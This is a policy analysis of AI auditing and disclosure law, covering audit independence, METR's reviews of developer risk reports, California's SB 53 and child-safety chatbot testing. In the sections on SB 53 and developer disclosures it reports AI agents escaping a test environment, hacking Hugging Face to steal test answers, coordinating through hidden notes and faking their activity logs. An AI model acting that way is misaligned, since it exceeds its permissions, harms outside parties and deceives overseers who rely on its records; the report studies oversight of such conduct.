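Financial auditing has a longer record. American public companies also choose and pay their auditors, but since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has inspected the auditors' work. Its most serious category of deficiency covers audits in which the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the largest firms' latest rates of such deficiencies, which the board published in August 2026.

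| Audit firm | Deficient in 2023 | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Smaller audit firms tend to do worse. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found faults in 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024, down from 46% the year before. For audits of brokerage firms, the figure was 66% in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

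These rates probably overstate the problem across all audits, because inspectors choose most audits that they examine for signs of risk. The board also cautions in its report on Deloitte (PCAOB (2026)) that a deficient audit does not necessarily mean that the company misstated its accounts. But a reader who relies on an auditor's signature assumes that the auditor did the work. In 2023, more than twenty years after Congress created the board, inspectors found that this was untrue of about one in four Big Four audits they examined.

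The fall to 8% might show that inspections eventually work. EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that the inspectors may instead have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 14% to 17%. The post acknowledges that this explanation is speculative because the inspection process is secret. Outsiders can't tell from the rate alone whether audits improved or inspections became more lenient.

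The same could happen to AI audits. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses IVOs under the FRONTIER Act, and a new administration could want fewer faults found. A regulator that repeats auditors' checks should therefore publish how it chose which checks to repeat and what it found, so that outsiders can notice a sudden change.

### Gujarat's four changes and the FRONTIER Act

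The FRONTIER Act contains parts of what worked in Gujarat. The table compares the four changes made there with the U.S. House text of the bill, first for the annual compliance audit and then for the IVO's adequacy assessment.

| Change in Gujarat | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers assigned the auditor | Developer chooses | Developer chooses a licensed IVO |
| A central fund paid a flat fee | Developer pays, but the fee may not depend on the result | No rule on fees in the bill |
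| Engineers repeated a random 20% of readings | No repeat checks | Officials may order a repeat assessment |
| Accurate auditors earned more | No equivalent | No bonus, but an IVO can lose its licence for poor work |

Under the ban on fees that depend on results, Northgate cannot offer its auditor a bonus for a clean report, but it can still replace the auditor with a more lenient one next year, which is the greater danger. The bill also does not limit how many years the same auditor may serve. Even Gujarat's old rules had such a limit, and auditors there still hid most violations.

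The ban also does not apply to IVOs. The Under Secretary must write rules on their conflicts of interest and make them report their funding sources, so a ban could follow. As written, the bill has a stricter payment rule for auditors, who check records, than for IVOs, which judge whether a model is safe enough.

The bill's repeat assessments are its closest equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks. The Under Secretary may order one at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. But the bill does not require officials to order any or to use a different IVO, so the original one could end up checking its own work. Millrace, the mid-sized developer, would face no repeat assessments, because the power covers only very large developers.

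Random checks could work well for compliance audits, even if each covered only a small part of the work. Suppose Northgate's framework contains 50 promises that an auditor can check, and the auditor wrongly reports that the company kept five of them. A second auditor then picks ten of the 50 at random and checks them properly. The chance that all ten miss the five false results is:

(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 0.31

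The second auditor would therefore find at least one false result 69% of the time. If the first auditor did the same the next year and faced a new check, its chance of being caught at least once would rise to about 90%. An auditor that could lose its licence would probably not take that risk. The bill does not license compliance auditors, so Congress would have to create another penalty.

Paying auditors centrally would need only a modest change to the bill, which already charges large developers fees to cover the cost of registering them. Congress could add the cost of audits to those fees and have the Under Secretary assign auditors at random from an approved list. Northgate would still pay for its audits but could no longer dismiss an auditor for a bad report. It might reasonably object to giving its secrets to a firm it had not chosen, and the Under Secretary would have to exclude auditors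 with ties to its competitors.

Paying auditors for accuracy is harder to copy. In Gujarat, researchers could check the auditors' readings against the engineers' readings. A second auditor could check the date of a pathogen test in the same way. But if two IVOs disagree about whether the test is hard enough, an official has no correct answer to judge them against. Adequacy assessments therefore depend more on the assessor's independence than compliance audits do, and the bill's payment rules are weakest for these assessments.

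The bill would at least reveal some of these problems. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how independent the IVOs are and whether there are enough of them. That might lead to better rules after a few years, but by then Northgate would have chosen its IVO.

### How much an auditor would need to see

Even an auditor with no reason to please Northgate can report only what it can examine. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditor can examine. At the lowest level, AAL-1, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. The auditor can question several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and switch some safety filters on and off. For information about the company, the auditor relies largely on an organisation chart, written statements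 and interviews with key staff.

At AAL-2, the auditor also sees samples of training and testing logs, records of past incidents, and documents showing who approved each release. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. The vice-president at Northgate who waived two safety tests to meet a deadline would be much easier to catch, because the auditor could read the release checklist and see that the tests were missing. An AAL-1 auditor might learn only that the vice-president was responsible for safety.

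In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-2, unlike the two levels above it, could be ready by mid-year if developers and auditors agreed on methods and ways to protect secrets.

They also warn that an accurate audit of one product can give a misleading picture of the company. Northgate's own chatbot might refuse to discuss suicide methods with a teenager, while the version it rents to Fernlight runs without the same filters. Or Northgate might add long-term memory to its chatbot a week after the audit. An auditor who tested only the main chatbot on one day would miss both.

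The proposal goes further than the state laws on harm to children. It would have auditors cover emotional dependence on AI and the facilitation of self-harm, along with misuse, unintended behaviour and security. An auditor with AAL-2 access would be well placed to examine dependence and self-harm if the law or the company's plan called for it.

Outsiders had much less access at the end of 2025. Most evaluators had only the access that any customer has, and companies did not invite them to repeat their tests after a model was updated. In a few trials, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also examined models' written reasoning or internal documents before a release. These arrangements were voluntary. Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, likewise leaves the timing and depth of outside assessments to the developer.

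### What METR found

METR, a research non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, has had some of the deepest access that developers have granted. It takes no payment for its assessments, although developers give it free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. That page lists eleven model evaluations between January 2025 and September 2026. METR carried out eight in partnership with developers and three, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, without the companies' involvement.

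An evaluator's partnership with a developer can still be narrow in scope. When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it had ten business days of access and used five tasks to test how far the model could speed up AI research. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR said it had not set out to check whether Anthropic complied with any threshold in its policies, so this test of the model should not be treated as a compliance audit.

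METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to an audit. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and METR judges whether the evidence supports the argument. Brundage and colleagues count an early review of a report on sabotage by AI models among the first AAL-1 audits. In March, METR (2026) published a later review of the unredacted sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly.

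The next review was more critical. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low, based partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and that its argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

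METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. A compliance auditor might have passed the same report because Anthropic had written and published it. METR found the faults because it asked whether the reasoning was sound, as an IVO would have to.

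In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the August edition. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But it thought those models could plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Developers' frameworks usually require extra precautions when a model crosses a threshold, so a company that judges its own models has a reason to decide that they fall just short.

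For that review, METR used extensive private data from Anthropic, which it also used in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made cuts and to say whether they mattered. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it showed.

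METR has also tried assessing several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' raw reasoning and see private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start running on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not yet make such an operation hard to shut down.

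The companies could not veto that report, but any of them could have left the project without the public learning that it had taken part. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies affected its decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though parents or legislators might have found them useful.

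These reviews show that outsiders can find real faults in a developer's safety work, even ones as small as a single miscounted answer. They are weaker evidence about the audits in the FRONTIER Act, because METR takes no fee and Anthropic volunteered for review. A company can also withdraw METR's access. Northgate's auditor would have a legal right of access but would depend on Northgate for its income. A law that combined that right with central payment would remove both problems.

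Legal access might not be enough, because a model could solve a hard problem without writing down any reasoning for an assessor to read.

### Enough auditors to choose from

Voluntary arrangements have not yet made independent audits routine. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits, though it credited Anthropic with a commitment to use third parties. A legal requirement would create demand for these audits but would not immediately increase the number of people able to do them.

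The number of auditors also affects how independent they can be. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, so the researchers could assign them at random and drop a bad one without stopping the audits. If the Under Secretary had licensed only two IVOs, revoking one licence might leave several developers without an assessor. A regulator would already hesitate to put one of the Big Four accounting firms out of business, because together they audit companies that make up about 80% of the American stock market by value.

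The largest developers might not need many assessors. Suppose six companies each need a report every six months, and each report takes a team of twelve people four months. Each team could complete three reports a year, so four teams, or 48 people, could write all twelve. That is a small number for an industry this size, but many people with the right skills work for the developers or hope to. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for anyone moving between a developer and an auditor. This would make auditors more independent but even scarcer at first.

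Brundage and colleagues also want a scheme to accredit AI auditors and a body like the PCAOB to check them. California has started to build something similar. In September 2026, Governor Newsom approved two bills that create a framework for outside audits and assessments of AI systems, according to MLex (2026). Such a state scheme could give federal officials a list of auditors to draw on, if its standards were high enough.

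Child safety audits would need a different and probably larger workforce. If 200 chatbot providers each needed a yearly audit, and a team of four could complete eight a year, the country would need 25 teams, or 100 people who understood both software and children. Small providers could afford only cheap audits, and when the price falls below the cost of the work, auditors may not do it properly, as happened in Gujarat. A legislature that wanted such audits should start with the few companies that have the most young users, pay the auditors from a common fund and have a random sample of their checks repeated.

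## Whether disclosure changes what developers do

In Gujarat, a regulator read the auditors' reports and could cut off a factory's electricity. Frontier AI laws rely more on publication, in the hope that developers will do their safety work better if they have to describe it publicly.

Disclosure changes what developers do through four steps. The developer publishes true information, and somebody outside the company understands it. That reader can then do something the developer would dislike, such as cancelling a contract or suing. Finally, the developer anticipates that response and changes its conduct beforehand. If any step fails, the law may produce many documents without making anyone safer.

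### Who could act on a published plan

| Step | Catastrophic risk | Harm to children |
|---|---|---|
| True information comes out | Developers publish frameworks and test results | Chatbot companies would publish test results and figures from chat logs |
| Somebody understands it | Evaluators, rival developers, specialist watchdogs | Psychologists, journalists, school officials, a few parents |
| That reader can act | Regulators and legislators | Parents, schools, app stores, attorneys general |
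| The company changes first | If it fears a penalty or a stricter law | If it fears lawsuits or losing users and contracts |

Customers are unlikely to do much about catastrophic risk. Suppose a bank reads that Northgate's safeguards against pathogen misuse are poor and considers changing supplier. The bank would pay the whole cost of switching, but a pandemic would threaten it just as much whichever model it used. Publishing such findings therefore puts little pressure on developers unless an official can act on them.

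Parents have a better reason to act, because a mother who deletes Fernlight's companion app protects her own son. A school can likewise refuse to renew a contract. But the son chose the app, probably likes it and may reinstall it without telling her. She would also need a figure she could compare across apps, and none of the three state frontier laws would provide one.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

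The best-known evidence that disclosure works comes from restaurants. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection in the window. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared inspection scores, revenue and hospital admissions before and after the change.

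Disclosure seemed to work at every step. Inspection scores rose. Revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California. Jin and Leslie argued that restaurants must have improved their hygiene, because diners moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole drop in admissions.

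In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the fall in illness. They used more hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors must report to the authorities. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades began.

An outbreak could mislead a careful study. Suppose a county normally has 100 admissions a year, an outbreak raises that to 125, and the next year it returns to 100. Admissions have fallen by 20% even though no kitchen has changed. Comparing the county with the whole state doesn't remove the error if the outbreak largely missed the north of the state.

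Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader then ran the same calculation on other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading. Those counties showed the same apparent effect, so the posted letter grades probably did not cause it.

The reanalysis removes the best evidence that the grades made diners healthier, but it does not prove that the grades were useless. The findings that scores rose and revenue shifted still stand, although the inspectors who awarded the scores knew that one point could drop a restaurant below an A. Restaurants are also an unusually favourable case for disclosure, because a diner sees a single letter at the door, understands it at once and can eat next door instead. A safety framework is a long technical document that the people most at risk are unlikely to read.

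The same mistake would be easy to make with chatbots. Legislatures tend to act after a bad year, and the next year is often more ordinary. If a state passed a disclosure law after a cluster of suicides and the number then fell, the law's sponsors might credit it for a fall that would have happened anyway. A fair test would need to compare the state with similar states that had no such law.

### California's first year

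California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and is the only frontier transparency law with a full year in force. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Several of these companies had published frameworks voluntarily before the law, so it probably did more to make frameworks detailed than to get companies to publish them.

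Some of the new detail was useful. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and the company's internal use of models. Meta explained more about how it identifies risks. But the reviewers thought frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds and did not always make clear who could stop a release. OpenAI's leaders could override its internal safety advisers, and xAI's procedures did not link dangerous test results to deployment decisions.

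Other changes weakened promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some made a pause depend on what competitors did. SB 53 allows such changes if the developer publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

A binding framework could even encourage companies to weaken their safety pledges. Before 2026, a company that broke a pledge to pause risked embarrassment. Now it risks a fine of up to $1 million, and its lawyers can remove that risk by rewriting the pledge. But competition would explain the retreat equally well, and the timing alone doesn't show which mattered more. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), took the report as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening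 before governments had built a lasting replacement.

Critics and defenders of SB 53 disagree partly about its purpose. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles of AI governance and concluded that it gets companies to disclose what they intend to do but does not verify that they comply. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start, arguing that detailed rules go out of date.

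*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes the law's aim as producing evidence for later policy. On that view, disclosures are mainly for legislators, who can use them to pass a better law. This aim is more modest than changing companies' conduct directly, and easier to meet, but it still requires companies to report the events that legislators need to know about.

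### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. It alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own safety framework called for (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Fortune). GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, the framework called for extra safeguards against a model that deceives its operators, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

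OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. It believed the model lacked that autonomy, but said it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests.

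Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should at least have clarified the rule before the release. A spokesperson for the state attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The first two steps of the chain worked here. OpenAI published its framework and safety report, and within days a small organisation with no special access compared them and found a possible breach. The process then stalled, because only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, and programmers who used the model had no particular reason to stop. By early December, the attorney general had announced no penalty under the act over this or any other release.

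A child protection plan could produce the same kind of argument. If Northgate promised special safeguards for "high-risk conversations with minors", a parents' group might think the phrase covered any talk of self-harm, while the company might insist it covered only explicit threats of suicide. Publishing the plan would let the group see the promise but would not settle which interpretation was right.

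### An escape that did not have to be reported

A more serious case came in the summer, when AI agents in an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI exploited a software flaw, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that around 1,200 agents had found a message board where agents left secret notes for one another, and that 700 joined the attack.

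OpenAI did not have to report any of this to California's Office of Emergency Services. An official from that office told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The law's short list of critical safety incidents covers events such as an injury, a death or dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model outside an evaluation, and nobody was hurt. The FRONTIER Act would do better because it counts a loss of control even if nobody is injured.

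The public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it and let in outside investigators, including METR. But it limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can't easily find out, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The state may share the reports with legislators and other agencies, but the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

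Enforcement came through older laws. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August, and his office served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

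On its front page, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, which the state treats as a sign of serious gaps in the company's monitoring. No court has yet tested these allegations.

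The lawsuit supports one part of the case for disclosure, because the state could compare the company's published assurances with its conduct. The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October over its statements about children are relying on the same idea.

Outsiders learn little about what happens inside a frontier AI developer. The California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted communications. If a prosecutor with subpoena powers struggles to get the details, parents will not find them in a safety framework.

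### The two indices

Most people will never compare frameworks, but they might look at a score. Two indices grade AI developers, and they measure quite different things.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much a company discloses, giving it one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. The indicators cover how the company built a model, what the model can do and how people use it. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., December 2025), scored 13 companies. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

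The rise in 2024 is evidence that scoring developers can change their behaviour. In that round, they published information on an average of about 17 indicators that they had not disclosed before. Scores later fell, partly because the test became harder. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. All these scores predate SB 53, so they cannot show the law's effect.

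A company could earn a point on this index by accurately publishing alarming results, so a high score does not mean that a model is safe.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their conduct as well as their openness. For the July edition, seven experts reviewed evidence about nine companies, organised into 37 indicators and six domains. They graded each company from A to F in every domain, and the institute averaged the grades. The table shows the main results, along with those for three of the six domains.

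| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | B- | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D | C- |
| xAI | D | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D- | D- |
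| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | D- | F |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four received lower grades, three kept the same grade, and only Meta improved. The evidence ends on June 3, 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect, so it is too early to call the law a failure. The grades also depend on the panel's judgment, and a drop from C+ to C may reflect a small change in the underlying score. Still, the index shows no sign that companies became safer after they were required to publish their plans.

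Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all did better on information sharing than they did overall, as one would expect if companies found it easier to publish information than to reduce risk.

Neither index has a separate category for children. The closest is the AI Safety Index's domain on current harms, where the new concern reviewers singled out was military use. The key findings do not mention children. A school choosing a chatbot for thirteen-year-olds could not safely treat Anthropic's B- as a judgment on how Claude talks to children that age.

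Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examines how 13 organisations document the effects of their models after release, which is closer to what a school would need. It found uneven progress and warned that companies increasingly share information in private. Recent laws contribute to this because incident reports made under them go only to officials.

### When developers publish bad news about their own models

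Developers sometimes publish findings that make them look bad. Mission Local reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed further incidents after the Hugging Face attack in which AI agents had acted without permission. AI systems at Anthropic and Meta had got into the working computer systems of other organisations.

SB 53 did not cover these incidents, so the public might never have heard of them if the companies had not disclosed them. Together, the disclosures showed that OpenAI was not the only developer whose agents had broken into other people's systems, which no single company's report could have established.

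Readers could not check whether the companies had disclosed everything. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident that had not been public, in which agents hijacked a German website.

The records behind a company's account may be unreliable too. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. An outsider who saw only a company's summary of such logs could not detect this.

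None of these incidents concerns a chatbot's effect on children. A comparable admission about children might be that Northgate's chatbot handles a first mention of suicide well but becomes less reliable after a month of daily conversation with a teenager. Parents would badly want to know that, but Northgate's lawyers would be just as eager to keep it private, because every family suing the company would quote it.

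### Does disclosure punish candour?

Companies that look for faults and report them may suffer more than companies that do neither. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is an example. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "High" threshold but was treating it as though it did. The Midas Project based its complaint on that cautious rating. If OpenAI had rated the model one level lower, it would not have faced awkward questions about missing safeguards.

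The Hugging Face attack is a weaker example. OpenAI's disclosure preceded an investigation and a lawsuit, but Hugging Face already knew about the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. And the state is suing over the alleged conduct and the earlier assurances, not over the disclosure.

Supporters of mandatory disclosure reply that requiring every developer to publish its failures removes the penalty for doing so. Northgate looks dangerous if it publishes alone, but if every developer must publish, readers can see that all chatbots sometimes fail and find out which fails least. A company would also find it harder to drop an embarrassing figure from next year's report.

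This works only if companies have to run the same tests. Suppose Northgate and a rival have equally safe chatbots, each of which gives a harmful answer in 0.4% of conversations about self-harm. Northgate tests 10,000 conversations and finds about 40 harmful answers. The rival tests 100. The chance that it finds none at all is:

0.996^100 ≈ 0.67

So the rival could truthfully report no failures two times out of three. A newspaper comparing "40 failures" with "no failures" would make Northgate look worse for having tested more, and next year Northgate might test only 100 conversations too. Requiring developers to publish results without requiring them to test properly could therefore leave everyone knowing less.

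A regulator could prevent this by fixing the number, length and subject of the test conversations and requiring companies to publish rates with a margin of error. SB 53 does neither and lets each developer design its own tests. A legislature could also reduce the fine for a fault a company finds and reports itself, while keeping the full penalty for one it hides.

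## Whether an audit can measure harm to children

A regulator that set the number and length of test conversations would still have to decide what topics they should cover and what counts as a failure. Researchers made progress on both questions in 2025 and 2026 by having simulated teenagers talk to chatbots. These tests measure what a chatbot says to a child. Finding out whether the child is worse off afterwards is much harder, and the child safety audits in recent bills hardly attempt it.

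### What an auditor would examine

An auditor of Northgate's chatbot would have five main things to check.

| Subject | How an auditor could test it | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Age estimation | Compare the system's guesses with the confirmed ages of volunteers | Teenagers who deliberately pose as adults |
| Replies about self-harm and sex | Open test accounts as minors and hold simulated conversations | Situations that nobody thought to test |
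| Long conversations | Keep one conversation going for hundreds of exchanges and repeat the risky prompts | Changes that depend on a real child's attachment |
| Parental controls | Link a parent's test account to a child's, then try to get round each setting | Whether real parents find and use the controls |
| Incident handling | Submit test complaints and trace a sample of real ones to their outcome | Incidents that nobody reported |

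Parental controls and incident handling are the easiest to audit. The auditor can set a one-hour limit, see whether the chatbot stops, and time how long an alert takes to reach the parent. The company's records should show who read each complaint and what they did about it. Age estimation and the chatbot's conversations are harder to audit because every system makes some mistakes, so the auditor has to measure how often each one fails.

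### Estimating a user's age

Most protections for minors work only if the company knows which users are minors. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* found that only nine of the 25 chatbots it examined had procedures for verifying age.

Suppose Northgate has 10 million users, of whom 10% are minors. Its system correctly identifies 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of the adults for minors:

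- Minors treated as adults: 1,000,000 × 0.10 = 100,000
- Adults restricted as minors: 9,000,000 × 0.05 = 450,000

A system that sounds accurate would therefore leave 100,000 minors without protection, and adults would hold a third of the 1.35 million accounts it labelled as belonging to minors. Northgate could identify more minors by treating more doubtful cases as children, but this would also restrict more adults. An auditor can measure both kinds of error, but a legislature has to decide how many errors of one kind to accept to reduce the other.

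To measure the errors, the auditor needs volunteers with confirmed ages. If the system identified 900 out of 1,000 such minors, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, so among a million minors it could miss from about 80,000 to 120,000. Test accounts would not help much, because the user would be an adult or an AI model pretending to be fourteen. The auditor should also report the results separately for each age, since a system with a good average could still miss most seventeen-year-olds.

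### Tests with simulated teenagers

The most detailed test so far is *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Twelve clinicians helped design it and wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17. An AI model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 chatbots. A second model assessed the replies against 22 criteria, such as whether the chatbot had noticed a risk of suicide or encouraged emotional dependence.

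The researchers ran every scenario with and without a hidden instruction that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence. The percentages in the table are the share of applicable criteria that chatbots failed, not the share of conversations that went wrong.

| What the chatbot had to handle | Failures without the instruction | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|
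| All criteria together | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

The instruction greatly reduced failures on dependence but not on indirect signs of suicide risk. An auditor who looked only at the overall rate would miss this difference. Mock and colleagues tested the models through the interfaces that other companies use to rent them. The results may therefore apply more to an app like Fernlight's, which runs on a rented model, than to an assistant whose developer has added its own protections for teenagers.

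The researchers copied conversations at chosen points and continued each copy with a different reply, so the simulated teenager accepted a refusal in one copy and pushed back in another. Without the instruction, pushing back raised failure rates on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse by 10 to 12 percentage points and made more than 80% of the chatbots worse, which a test that stopped at the first refusal would have missed.

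In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested products through their public interfaces, as an auditor of Northgate's chatbot would have to. They ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each, in which simulated users thought about suicide or planned it. An AI judge flagged harmful behaviour, such as validating hopelessness or giving methods, and could flag the same reply more than once.

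| Product | Average flags per conversation | Conversations with five or more flags |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI and Replika | 12.0–17.4 | 58–95% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 65–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 4.5 | 28–43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 10–23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10–23% |

The ranges cover different stages of the crisis and, for the companion apps, different characters. Gemini's average is calculated from the overall average of 5.0 for the four general assistants. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did far better than the companion apps, but the judge still flagged something in nearly half of their conversations.

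The simulated users included adults as well as a teenage boy and girl, so these failure rates are not specific to minors. The judge was an OpenAI model and might have favoured OpenAI's product, but a modest bias would not explain such large differences between products. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja, 2026) likewise found that Replika often mirrored or normalised self-harm and disordered eating, though that test was not specific to minors either.

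Smaller studies show how much the results depend on what a chatbot is asked. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* tested ten chatbots on six bad ideas from fictional teenagers. The two companion bots endorsed 58% of the ideas and the eight therapy bots 25%. All ten responded to explicit talk of suicide or violence, but three supported a depressed girl who wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity". The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which a chatbot gave harmful replies to a fictional thirteen-year-old 44% of the time. The review also reports that newer models respond much better to explicit statements about suicide.

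Nobody can rank products by comparing 44% in one study with 25% in another, because the studies counted different things. A standard test would make results comparable, but the regulator would have to replace the test's scenarios regularly and keep some secret so that companies could not train for them.

### What a test without failures would prove

If chatbots improve, an auditor might run 3,000 test conversations about self-harm without finding one harmful reply. That would not mean the failure rate was zero. If the true rate were p, the chance of 3,000 clean conversations would be (1 − p)^3,000. At 95% confidence, the highest rate that fits the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

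(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

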